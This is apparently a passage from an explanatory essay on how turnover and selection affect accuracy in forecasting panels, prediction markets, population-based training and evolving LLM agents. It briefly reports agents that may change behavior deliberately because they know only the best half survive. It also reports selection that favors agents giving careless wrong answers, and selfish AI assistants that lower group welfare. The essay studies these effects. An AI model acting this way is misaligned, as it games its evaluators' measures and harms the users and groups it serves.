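In the spring, Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots performed about equally well, but performance got clearly worse as teams grew to 30, 50 and beyond. In Metaculus' human crowd, by contrast, the best few forecasters never clearly beat the whole crowd. Many bots run on the same few language models, so their errors may be highly correlated, which would favor small teams.

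Bots also make it harder to tell stayers from entrants. When a developer replaces the model behind an account, the account keeps its track record even though a different forecaster now makes its predictions. If the developer keeps the old model, its knowledge goes out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark on which models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged.

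In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete directly with the public. A simple Metaculus bot finished 37th in summer 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, partway through the summer 2026 Cup. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, regards such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

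The other common comparison is with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. The company, which sells superforecasters' services, reports that language models have not equalled them in its work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. It also cites the Pros' large lead in Metaculus' tournaments, but that lead had nearly disappeared by the spring. By November, Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) judged that specialized AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models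 are about six months behind the specialized ones.

This means a platform's entrants can now be as accurate as its best members from their first day. In the plateau formula, E rises sharply, and replacing people lowers members' accuracy less. Whether the aggregate judgment improves as much depends on what the newcomers know that the crowd doesn't. Metaculus kept bots and Pros in separate teams, so its spring results don't show what bots would add to a human median.

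On ForecastBench's market questions, a bot can score well while adding almost nothing, like a person who copies the consensus. Entrants receive the current price from a prediction market or a similar platform, and the bot can stay close to it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, finds that 442 of the forecasters tested by August had scored worse than that price. None, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested.

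## Prediction markets and the arrival of new traders

A prediction market selects judges automatically, because traders who win bets have more money to bet and so more influence on later prices. New traders bring in money that wins and losses in the market haven't yet increased or reduced.

### Betting as Bayesian updating

Take the earlier example of two traders, here called Ann and Ben, who follow the Kelly rule and start with half the money each. Ann gives every event a probability of 80% and Ben gives it 40%, so the first price is 60 cents. Eight of the next ten events happen. Each event that happens doubles Ann's money relative to Ben's (0.8/0.4), and each one that doesn't cuts it to a third (0.2/0.6). After ten events the ratio is

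2⁸ × (1/3)² ≈ 28

Ann then holds about 97% of the money, and the price is about 79 cents.

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Someone who at first thought the true rate was equally likely to be 80% or 40% would, after the same ten events, be 97% sure that it was 80%. The market reaches the same weights even though neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind.

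They also prove a limit on how far the market can fall behind its best trader. They measure accuracy by log loss, which is −ln of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. Over any series of events,

market's total loss ≤ trader's total loss + ln(1/w)

where w is the trader's starting share of the money. For Ann the last term is 0.69, however many events follow. For a trader who starts with a thousandth of the money it is 6.9. The proof is short. A trader's final share equals w × e^(market's loss − her loss), and nobody can own more than all the money.

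### The market selection hypothesis

The market selection hypothesis holds that traders with poor forecasts lose their money to traders with better ones, until only good forecasts affect the price. LeBaron (2007), in *Wealth Evolution and Distorted Financial Forecasts*, traces the idea to Alchian in 1950 and Friedman in 1953.

*On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (Badulina, Shatilovich and Zhitlukhin, 2024) proves that, with a fixed set of traders, the market's forecast converges to the correct probabilities if one trader always gives those probabilities and keeps betting at least some minimum fraction of her money. This holds whatever the other traders do, and nobody needs to know in advance which trader is right.

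But a market may have no such trader. If the event happens 70% of the time, Ann still ends up with all the money, because 80% is closer to the truth than 40%. The price then settles at 80 cents, which is 10 cents too high even though the best trader now sets it.

The price may not settle if people bet more cautiously. Many bettors consider full Kelly stakes too risky and bet a fixed fraction of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to betting the full Kelly stake as if the probability were a weighted average of one's own estimate and the market's. Suppose Ann and Ben each bet a fifth of the Kelly stake. When Ann holds nearly all the money, the price is near 80 cents, and Ben bets as if the probability were 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80%, or 72%. He gains because 72% is closer to 70% than Ann's forecast is. When Ben holds nearly all the money, the price is near 40 cents, Ann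 bets as if the probability were 48%, and she gains. Neither goes broke, and the price keeps moving between their beliefs.

Bottazzi and Giachini analyzed markets of this kind in *Far from the madding crowd* (2019). Except in special cases, prices don't converge to the true probability, even on average. A surviving trader's beliefs can also be at least as close to the true probability as the price is.

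LeBaron objects that how fast an investor's wealth grows depends on the size of her bets as well as the quality of her forecasts. He simulated investors who forecast weekly stock returns and divided their money between a stock and a safe asset. If their attitude to risk led them to bet as the Kelly rule prescribes, money flowed to the best forecasting rules. With other attitudes to risk, it flowed to rules that were far from the best. In his model, an investor twice as cautious as a Kelly bettor buys half as much stock on the same forecast. She would hold the fastest-growing portfolio only if she overestimated the stock's advantage over the safe asset by a factor of about two, so an exaggerated forecast can make her wealth grow faster than an accurate one.

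Selection by wealth can also be slow. When the investors in LeBaron's simulation differed only in caution, the fastest-growing strategy took 30 to 40 simulated years to pull clearly ahead. Ann needed only ten events because she and Ben disagreed so widely.

### Adding new money

All these models start with a fixed set of traders, whose money only changes hands. Suppose instead that newcomers arrive before every event, and that their money makes up a fraction a of the new total. Every existing trader's share is then multiplied by 1 − a each time. Over T events, the limit becomes

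market's total loss ≤ trader's total loss + ln(1/w) + T × ln(1/(1 − a))

The last term grows with every event, so the market can stay behind its best trader forever.

If that trader's probabilities are correct, the formula gives the actual long-run gap as well as a limit on it. Her share grows when the price is wrong and shrinks when newcomers arrive. The two effects balance when the market's average loss exceeds hers by ln(1/(1 − a)) per event. The table assumes that the event happens 80% of the time, as Ann believes, and that all newcomers agree with Ben. The last column gives the constant price that would produce the same loss.

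| New money per event (a) | Market's extra loss per event | Equivalent constant price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 cents |
| 1% | 0.01 | 74 cents |
| 5% | 0.05 | 65 cents |
| 10% | 0.11 | 58 cents |
| 20% | 0.22 | 48 cents |
| 30% | 0.33 | 40 cents |

The actual price keeps moving because each result shifts money between Ann and the others, and each arrival shifts it back. Once new money exceeds about 28% per event, Ann can't win fast enough to keep up, and her share shrinks to nothing.

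This is the market's version of the plateau. In the neutral comparison, newcomers arrive at the same rate but bets don't move money between traders, and the price drifts to 40 cents. So at 10% new money, selection still makes the price much more accurate than in the neutral comparison, though slightly less accurate than the opening price of 60 cents.

The newcomers do harm in this example because they are all wrong in the same direction. If their errors offset one another, so that their average estimate, weighted by money, was 80%, they would do no harm. Withdrawals can also change how much influence each trader has. As LeBaron notes, shares of wealth don't change if everybody spends the same fraction of their wealth. But if Ann regularly cashes in her winnings and Ben doesn't, she loses influence just as she would if new money had arrived.

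### Who makes money on Polymarket

Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, has public trading records, so researchers can check whether money goes to the better judges. Gomez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung checked this in *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026). According to The Jerusalem Post, the study covered 1.72 million accounts and about $13.8 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025, and compared traders' results with 10,000 simulations in which the outcomes of their trades were random. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* (2026) reports that the study classified 3.1% of accounts as skilled, meaning that chance could not explain their gains. Another 0.1% were market makers, who post offers for other people to accept.

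Of the accounts that qualified as skilled in one sample, 44% qualified again in a separate one. By luck alone, only about 3% would have. In a parallel test of actively managed mutual funds, the repeat rate was roughly 10%. Some of the other 56% of skilled accounts may have been skilled but traded too little in the second sample to pass the test.

Profit alone was a much poorer guide to skill. Only 12% of the biggest winners beat the simulations, and about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. Much of the money that moves prices therefore belongs to people who were just lucky. Past earnings were also a weak guide in the Good Judgment Project's markets.

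Prices were closer to the eventual outcome when skilled traders made up a larger share of the activity. This could happen even if those traders did nothing to improve prices and only joined once the outcome was becoming clear. But Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, adds that their trades predict later prices, react to news as soon as it arrives and make prices more accurate throughout a market's life. These findings are better evidence that skilled traders move prices toward the truth.

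Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, are more cautious about skill. They analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Profits would likely be concentrated like this even if luck decided every bet, because a few people bet most of the money. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the top 1% of wallets (Polymarket accounts) made up 79.2% of financial participation. Heavy betting also doesn't imply a broad record, since only three of the 100 wallets that traded the most money were among the 100 that traded on the most events.

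Akey and colleagues found that traders' monthly performance was modestly persistent, but they warn that this may reflect sample selection instead of skill. A test of persistence can include only accounts that trade in more than one month, and people who return may differ from those who stop. Turnover can therefore distort the measurement of skill as well as the price. Their result is compatible with the 44% figure because a single month is a short record and extreme results regress to the mean.

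They also found that successful traders mostly post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept whatever price is available. Successful traders therefore earn some of their profit by waiting, and that profit gives them more influence over prices without showing that they forecast better.

Other traders can try to do their own selection by copying the winners' bets. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia, 2026) describes a system built to do this in real time. Wallets with profitable histories behaved very differently from one another, and it was hard for a follower to turn their past results into returns.

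### What unskilled traders do to prices

Economists use the term "noise traders" for people who trade without useful information. Their money can push a price away from the truth, as the newcomers' money did in Ann and Ben's market. It can also make prices more accurate, because informed people need someone to win money from. Gomez-Cram sees Polymarket this way, with the majority's losses funding the informed minority.

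PredictIt, an American political market, limited each trader to $850 per contract, which kept winners from using their winnings to gain influence. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found that its traders' politics affected their bets in 2016. Registered Democrats placed 36% of their shares on Trump, compared with 58% for registered Republicans. In 2024 on Kalshi, which had no such cap, people who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris. Among traders with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, bets were unrelated to the politics of the trader's home area.

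PredictIt was also less accurate than four markets without a cap in the 2024 presidential race. Its Brier score was 0.219, against 0.166 to 0.185 for those markets and 0.241 to 0.252 for three models based on polls. These scores correspond roughly to giving Trump a constant chance of 53% on PredictIt, 57% to 59% on the other markets and 50% or 51% in the models. But they all depend on one result, and the ranking would have reversed if Harris had won. The evidence on how people bet is therefore more informative than the scores.

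The best evidence that noise traders pay for accuracy comes from *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), which studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. In one market, people bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. After his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity members traded on the news, and the price of "Yes" fell from roughly 70 cents to 30. Bezos didn't attend, so the trades had made the price more accurate, at the expense of traders on the other side, including people who had posted offers.

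Market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in markets about a single person or company, more than twice the 0.82 cents they earned in markets about things like inflation or stock indexes. They made this profit even though inside knowledge is most valuable in markets about a single person or company, and losses to informed traders ought to drive makers out. They lost an average of 23.13 cents on a losing contract and gained only 16.34 on a winning one, but they won 63.4% of the time because the people who accepted their offers bought "Yes" too eagerly. That overpayment covered what the makers lost to informed traders and kept them in the market.

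The same data also support the first view. "Yes" prices in these markets were too high across the whole range of probabilities, so the eager traders whose money funds informed trading also leave an error in the forecast. Competition between makers and informed traders hasn't removed that error.

*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and gives a reason why such errors last. Misguided bets can attract informed traders who profit from correcting the price, but the error can last if few informed traders bet against it. The economist Siemroth argues that people with more money at stake have stronger reasons to inform themselves. On that theory, a million dollars spread over many newcomers with small stakes would lead to less research than the same sum held by a few traders.

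### Growth, exits and accuracy

The Jerusalem Post reports that active accounts on Polymarket rose from about 1,600 in December 2023 to more than 519,000 in December 2025, an average growth of about 27% a month. At that rate, about a fifth of each month's active accounts would have been new or returning even if nobody had left.

How much newcomers affect a price, however, depends on their share of the money, which may be much smaller than their share of traders. The Edge Singapore reports that almost half of the two million wallets active since early 2025 had won or lost less than $10. Some newcomers are also skilled. Kalshi first listed election contracts in October 2024, a month before the vote, so even its busiest election traders were new to that market.

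Accuracy has not clearly improved as the number of users has grown. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) examines 6,797 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that might inform a decision, leaving out most sports and entertainment. Their accuracy improved until early 2025 but not afterward. More trading went with greater accuracy only among markets that lasted at least 90 days. One explanation the article offers is that popular topics attract less informed traders first and experts later. But the platforms' overall growth is a poor measure of activity in these markets, whose median trading volume fell while sports betting boomed.

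*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) found that cheap contracts on Kalshi won too rarely for their price and expensive ones slightly too often, so buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. The table uses the paper's yearly estimates of this error to calculate the average profit, before fees, on a "Yes" contract, which would be zero in every case if prices were accurate.

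| Year | Bought at 10 cents | Bought at 90 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −1.2 cents | +2.0 cents |
| 2022 | −1.4 cents | +0.5 cents |
| 2023 | −1.2 cents | +1.7 cents |
| 2024 | −1.3 cents | +2.5 cents |
| 2025 (to April) | −1.6 cents | 0.0 cents |

Bürgi and colleagues found some evidence that the bias weakened in 2025, but only for expensive contracts. Cheap ones remained as overpriced as before. The bias was largest in the least traded fifth of contracts, but among the rest they found no sign that heavier trading made prices more accurate.

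Less is known about who leaves. Traditional bookmakers often limit or ban customers who keep winning, which removes the people whose judgment is most useful. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* points out that Polymarket doesn't do this, and that growth in ordinary users makes it more attractive to professional traders. Both should help keep skilled traders there, but nobody appears to have published figures on how long they stay or how much of their winnings they withdraw.

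There also appears to be no estimate of *a*, the share of money that newcomers bring. Public trading records would help, but *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) cautions that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one. In these records, a trader who switches to a new wallet looks like one person leaving and another arriving.

Even complete records of when traders entered and left wouldn't show what the price would have been without the newcomers. Deleting the newcomers' trades from a market's history would still leave offers that other traders posted because they expected newcomers to accept them. A market operator could learn more by randomly choosing which of many similar markets to advertise to new users, then comparing the accuracy of prices in the advertised and unadvertised markets.

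## Population-based training and evolving agents

New traders and new panel members usually dilute the gains from selection. Population-based training largely avoids this problem because each entrant is an altered copy of a member that has just done well. It can still fail by copying too soon, copying members that were merely lucky, or copying the wrong thing.

### One round of population-based training

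One common version of the method that Jaderberg and colleagues introduced works like this:

1. Each model trains for a fixed number of steps with its current settings.
2. The program measures each model's performance.
3. If a model is in the bottom 20% of the population, the program picks another at random from the top 20%.
4. The program overwrites the weaker model's weights (the numbers it has learned) and settings with the stronger model's.
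5. It multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
6. Training continues from the copied weights.

The plateau formula can be used to compare copying with hiring. The top and bottom fifths of a bell curve average 1.4 standard deviations (σ) above and below the mean, a gap of 2.8σ. If the score accuracy (ρ) is 0.5, replacing the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth raises average skill by 0.2 × 2.8 × 0.5σ, or 0.28σ. A firm that replaced its worst fifth with recruits as good as its average member would gain half as much, and less in later rounds as its average rose above the recruits' level. Copies don't pull the average down, because they start at the winners' current level. In the Price equation's terms, every entrant has an ancestor in the old group.

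A higher replacement share therefore speeds up improvement at first, whereas in a human panel it lowers the plateau. The limit comes from σ, which shrinks because copies start out almost identical to their originals. As the members become more alike, the program has fewer differences to select on.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared their method with random search, which trains the same number of models with random settings and never copies any. On a set of 3D navigation and game tasks, the best of 40 models averaged 106% of human performance with copying and 93% without. On four Atari games, the figures were 181% and 147%. Copying only the weights or only the settings helped less than copying both. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and often worse results, while 20 to 40 models were enough for consistent gains.

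The output is only the highest-scoring model, so the error formula for averages doesn't apply and nothing offsets that model's mistakes. Random search has no turnover, so it isn't a neutral comparison. A neutral comparison would copy models just as often but choose which ones to copy at random.

### Replacing slow starters too soon

A program that compares models early can measure only what they have learned so far. This matters most for the learning rate, which sets the size of each learning step. Small steps refine a model's current solution and raise its score quickly, while large steps explore more widely and may eventually lead to something better. If the program compares models often, it keeps those with small steps, and soon the whole population is refining the same mediocre solution.

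Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, studied this problem in models that learn to move simulated bodies. A model controlling a humanoid can get stuck running on one leg, and its scores would have to fall a lot before it could learn to run properly. In one training run, a population stopped improving after 340 million steps.

The researchers trained 32 models at a time, compared them every million steps and repeated each experiment seven times. The table shows the best model's typical score, with the researchers' own method in the last column.

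| Body | Random search, 50 million steps | Standard method, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | Standard method, 1 billion | Multiple frequencies, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
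| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After 50 million steps, standard population-based training was ahead of random search or close to it on every body except the humanoid. After a billion steps, it was behind random search on four of the five bodies. On Walker2D, it gained almost nothing from the extra 950 million steps, while the best score from random search more than doubled.

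Comparing models less often helps, but it leaves poor models training for longer. The best interval also depends on the task. Among the four that the researchers tried, it was 50 million steps for the humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. Their remedy is to use several intervals at once. They split the 32 models into four groups of eight, which make their comparisons every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. Within each group, copies of the top quarter replace the bottom quarter. Better models from other groups can replace those in the third quarter, under a rule that depends on which group is faster:

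- If a model from a slower group beats one in a faster group, the faster group copies both its weights and its settings. The faster group has probably settled on a poor solution, so it starts again from a better one.
- If a model from a faster group beats one in a slower group, the slower group copies only its weights and combines them with the settings of its own best model. This keeps short-sighted settings out of the slower group.

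This method had the highest typical score on all five bodies at both points in training. It did worse when the groups always exchanged settings along with weights, or when they exchanged nothing.

A training program can keep slow learners without letting them affect its output, but a firm that keeps a promising newcomer has to use her forecasts while she learns.

### Lucky members

Copying a model that found a good tactic by luck during training can help, because the copies inherit its weights, and with them the tactic. Doulazmi and colleagues isolated this effect by giving all 32 models the same settings and never changing them. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying the best models still beat training 32 models independently.

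A model that scores well by luck, because its test cases were easy, has no extra skill to pass on. As one safeguard, Jaderberg and colleagues tried comparing two models' scores from their last ten games and copying the better model only if the difference was statistically significant.

The method in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* is more cautious, because testing a language model is slow and the test sets are small. On one benchmark, each test used 229 puzzles with two attempts at each. If the attempts were independent, a model that solves about three quarters of them would have a standard error of about two percentage points. The program therefore follows these rules:

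- It considers only the bottom quarter of models for any change.
- It compares models that have used the same amount of computing time, so a model doesn't win merely by having trained for longer.
- If a model is only slightly behind the best, the program leaves it alone. If the gap is moderate, it alters the model's settings but keeps its weights.
- It replaces the weights only if the gap exceeds both 5% of the best score and the standard deviation of the scores. With a best score of 80%, the gap must be more than four points.
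- After changing a model, it waits at least 40 minutes and usually two rounds of training before it can change that model again.

Ageing evolution deals with lucky scores by limiting how long any member can stay in the population. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) used it to search for designs for image-recognition networks. The program copies and alters designs that score well, but removes the oldest design instead of the worst.

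Suppose a population has 20 equally good designs, and test scores have a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The luckiest design will appear about 3.7 points better than average. If the program removes only the worst scorers, this design can stay indefinitely and keep producing copies because of one lucky score. With ageing, it leaves on schedule, and its line continues only if its altered copies earn good scores of their own.

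In the study, ageing outperformed the standard method, and the search produced the first evolved design to beat human-designed ones on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Correcting for luck may not fully explain the improvement, since ageing also stops old designs from dominating the population. A forecasting panel would lose more by using the same rule, because if it dismissed its longest-serving forecaster, no copy would inherit her skill.

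### Restoring variety

Copying can make a population too uniform even when the settings are fixed. In the experiment with identical settings, standard population-based training still performed worse than independent training on some bodies. The settings can't have caused this, so Doulazmi and colleagues attribute it to repeated copying of the same few models.

Random newcomers would restore variety, but an untrained model would probably come last at the next comparison, and the program would overwrite it before it had learned much. To prevent this, the program would have to protect newcomers for a while, which would take computing time away from models that were already good.

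Jaderberg and colleagues also used a method that takes less compute, in which they copied a good model's weights but sometimes drew the copy's settings afresh from the original range. The copy keeps the original model's skill and may learn in a very different way. This restores variety in the settings, but all the copies still start from the same solution.

Another approach is to protect members that behave differently. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose task changes from time to time. One method was a genetic algorithm, which randomly alters the weights of good models instead of training them. One version of it kept a weak member if no better one behaved like it. On a task where the controls changed repeatedly, this version's population learned the new controls after 57% of the changes, compared with 11% for the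 ordinary version.

However, the models forgot more of their earlier tasks, and the gain appeared only in the population's best member. A model made by averaging all the members' weights didn't improve, because the members had solved different tasks and their average solved none of them. Protecting variety this way therefore suits a group that can identify its best member, but may not help one that has to average its members.

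### How much of the gain comes from selection

Nisioti and colleagues also tested population-based training on changing tasks. Eight models took turns to train, and the worst fifth periodically copied the weights of the best fifth. The models' own settings stayed the same. Among the methods that used ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), this one best balanced learning new tasks with remembering old ones in eight of 18 experimental conditions.

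According to an appendix, most of this advantage came from making fewer updates, not from selection. The eight models shared one model's training budget, so each made an eighth of the usual number of updates. Models trained this way tend to lose their ability to learn as they make more updates, and fewer updates delay that loss. The researchers then trained a single model with an eighth of the updates and no copying. The table shows how well each version learned its tasks, on a scale from 0 (an untrained model) to 1 (the best result).

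| Task | One model, all updates | One model, an eighth of the updates | Eight models with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| MountainCar | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| CartPole | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The researchers conclude that selection isn't needed for Acrobot and MountainCar. But on the harder HalfCheetah task, an eighth of the updates was too few for a model to learn well. The single model scored 0.77 and 0.58 on two versions of the task, while the population scored 0.98 and 0.82. Copying let every member build on the best one's progress, which made up for the short training.

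*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, compared eight language models that copied one another with eight that trained independently. Every model had the same computing budget, so fewer updates can't explain the results. The benchmarks were Enigmata (logic puzzles), Nemotron (a mix of mathematics, science, programming and other tasks) and AppWorld (everyday jobs that an AI agent carries out through apps). In the table, the chosen model is the one with the best score on a separate validation set. All figures are percentages on the final test.

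| Benchmark | Average, independent | Average, with copying | Chosen model, independent | Chosen model, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

The average improved on every benchmark despite high turnover. In the Enigmata run, the program made 82 replacements among eight places, or about ten per place. But a developer usually wants only one model, and the chosen model improved less consistently. It was no better on Enigmata and worse on the AppWorld challenge set.

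Copying mattered most when training started with poor settings. In that case, independent models averaged 40.9% on Enigmata because their performance collapsed during training. Copying alone averaged 70.1%, and the full method, which also changes the settings, averaged 76.4%. When the initial settings were good, copying alone worked as well as the full method.

On Nemotron, the researchers also trained models with varied initial settings but without copying. These models averaged only 45.9%, but the chosen one scored 60.0%. The full method's chosen model scored 62.0% in the first run and 60.1% in a repeat, so copying added little to the best result. In the same test on AppWorld's normal tasks, the chosen model scored 72.8% without copying and 86.9% with it. Copying seems most useful as protection against runs that go wrong, and how much it improves the best model depends on the task.

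The independent models had no turnover, so these comparisons measure the effect of the whole system of copying the winners. They don't show what random copying would have achieved.

### A neutral comparison for AI agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that included random copying. The experiment placed 20 AI agents in a market that paid them to solve arithmetic problems. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each problem. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve a problem such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

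Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) it wrote. The program removed agents that went bankrupt. To replace each one, it picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and asked Claude to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents received no feedback and never learned the rules of the market, so they couldn't plan for those rules.

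In the neutral condition, agents had no money. The program removed two at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. The researchers ran each condition ten times. The last column gives the average number of the 20 original agents that still had descendants in the final round.

| Condition | Agents replaced per round | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round | Founding lines left |
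|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 0.74 | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 1.99 | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 2 | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

At first, agents lost money at about the same rate in both markets. An agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units per round in the accuracy market, and one that wrote 309 tokens per problem lost 209 in the token market. Either would usually go bankrupt within about five rounds. Breaking even took 80% accuracy in the accuracy market or 100 tokens per problem in the token market. Agents in the accuracy market exceeded 80%, so bankruptcies became rare. Agents in the token market still averaged 160 tokens at the end and were losing money, which helps to explain why turnover stayed high.

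Accuracy in the neutral condition rose by 29 points without any selection. With only ten runs, this rise wasn't statistically significant, but it may well be real. When Claude rewrites a prompt, it may tend to add detail and encourage more careful work, so repeated rewriting could improve accuracy whichever agents the program copies. This would be biased copying, in which the copying process itself pushes a trait in one direction.

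Comparing the first and last rounds can therefore give a misleading picture of selection:

- In the accuracy market, accuracy rose by 57 points, but the final figure was only 27 points above the neutral condition's.
- In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points, but the final figure was 57 points below the neutral condition's. Selection apparently had to overcome a tendency for accuracy to rise.

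Both differences from the neutral condition were statistically significant. Token use was also significantly lower in the token market than in the neutral condition, but it did not differ significantly between the accuracy market and the neutral condition. Rewriting may therefore have contributed as much as selection to the longer answers in the accuracy market.

The neutral condition had nearly the same number of replacements as the token market, but almost three times as many as the accuracy market. If each rewriting adds a little accuracy, the neutral condition overstates how much the accuracy market would have improved without selection. The 27-point gap would then underestimate what selection contributed. A better control would replace as many agents in each round as the accuracy market did, but choose them at random.

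Copying quickly reduces variety. Random replacement alone eliminated about 13 of the 20 founding lines. The token market, with nearly the same turnover, eliminated almost 19, and in eight of its ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

An earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), had no neutral condition. Its agents played a game in which one player gives up some resources and another receives twice that amount. The half of the agents with the most resources survived to the next generation, and new agents devised their strategies with advice from the survivors. The researchers ran the game twice in each generation and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of lucky pairings.

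Pilgrim and colleagues report that over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o and did not rise reliably among those based on Gemini 1.5. Selection might explain these differences, but so might the way each model turns advice into a new strategy. If Claude tends to produce a slightly more generous strategy than the ones it reads about, generosity will spread even when survival is random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't rule this out. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed a version of the experiment in which a random half survived and gave the same kind of advice. The agents also knew that only the best half would survive, so some may have changed their behavior deliberately.

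### Selection for the wrong trait

Accuracy fell in the token market, even though the market did not reward wrong answers, because agents that wrote less usually worked less carefully. Across all 1,751 agents in the three conditions, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Prompts from the final rounds included "You are a silent calculator" and "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation". Prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and check calculations.

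The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers chose the task partly because accuracy could rise or fall on it. A buyer who checked the answers would also have stopped paying such agents. The danger is greater where answers are hard to check and the cost of each one is easy to see. The population then improves on the operator's measure while getting worse at what the operator wants. Adding members or making the scores more precise wouldn't help, because the scores measure the wrong thing.

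A score can also reward individuals for behavior that harms the group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each had an AI assistant with either a collective or a selfish attitude. The assistants played games in groups of four or 64, and users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more.

In one game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool that doubles and is then divided equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with two units instead of one. But a contributor gets back only half of her unit in a group of four, and about 3% of it in a group of 64, so players who keep their unit always earn more than contributors in the same group.

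The table shows the results after 2,000 generations for this game and two others. In the second game, the group must contribute enough to prevent a disaster, and in the third, it shares a resource that can run out. Welfare is the group's total earnings on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
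|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pool | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster prevention | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The simulation had no neutral condition, but its rules suggest that about half of users would be collective on average if they copied one another regardless of earnings, because random changes switched users between the two attitudes equally often in each direction. Selection pushed the share far below half in groups of 64, but had little net effect in groups of four in two of the games. Willis and colleagues think this difference arises because small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperative players, who then earn more than players elsewhere. If half of all players are cooperative, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely cooperative, but practically no groups of 64 will be.

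These agents were playing games, and their welfare doesn't measure judgment. But the pattern resembles Mann and Helbing's model, in which rewarding individual accuracy made the group less accurate.

### The best agent and what the population can do

Returning only the best member also wastes what the others have learned. *The View from Nowhere* measured this in populations of AI coding agents by comparing the tasks that the best agent solved with those that at least one agent in the population had solved. The agents all used the same language model, but each had its own prompts, tools and supporting code, which later generations modified.

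With an existing method, the best agent solved an average of 70.0% of 60 software-repair tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark, while the population as a whole had solved 84.2%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, the figures were 85.6% and 100%, also a gap of about 14 percentage points.

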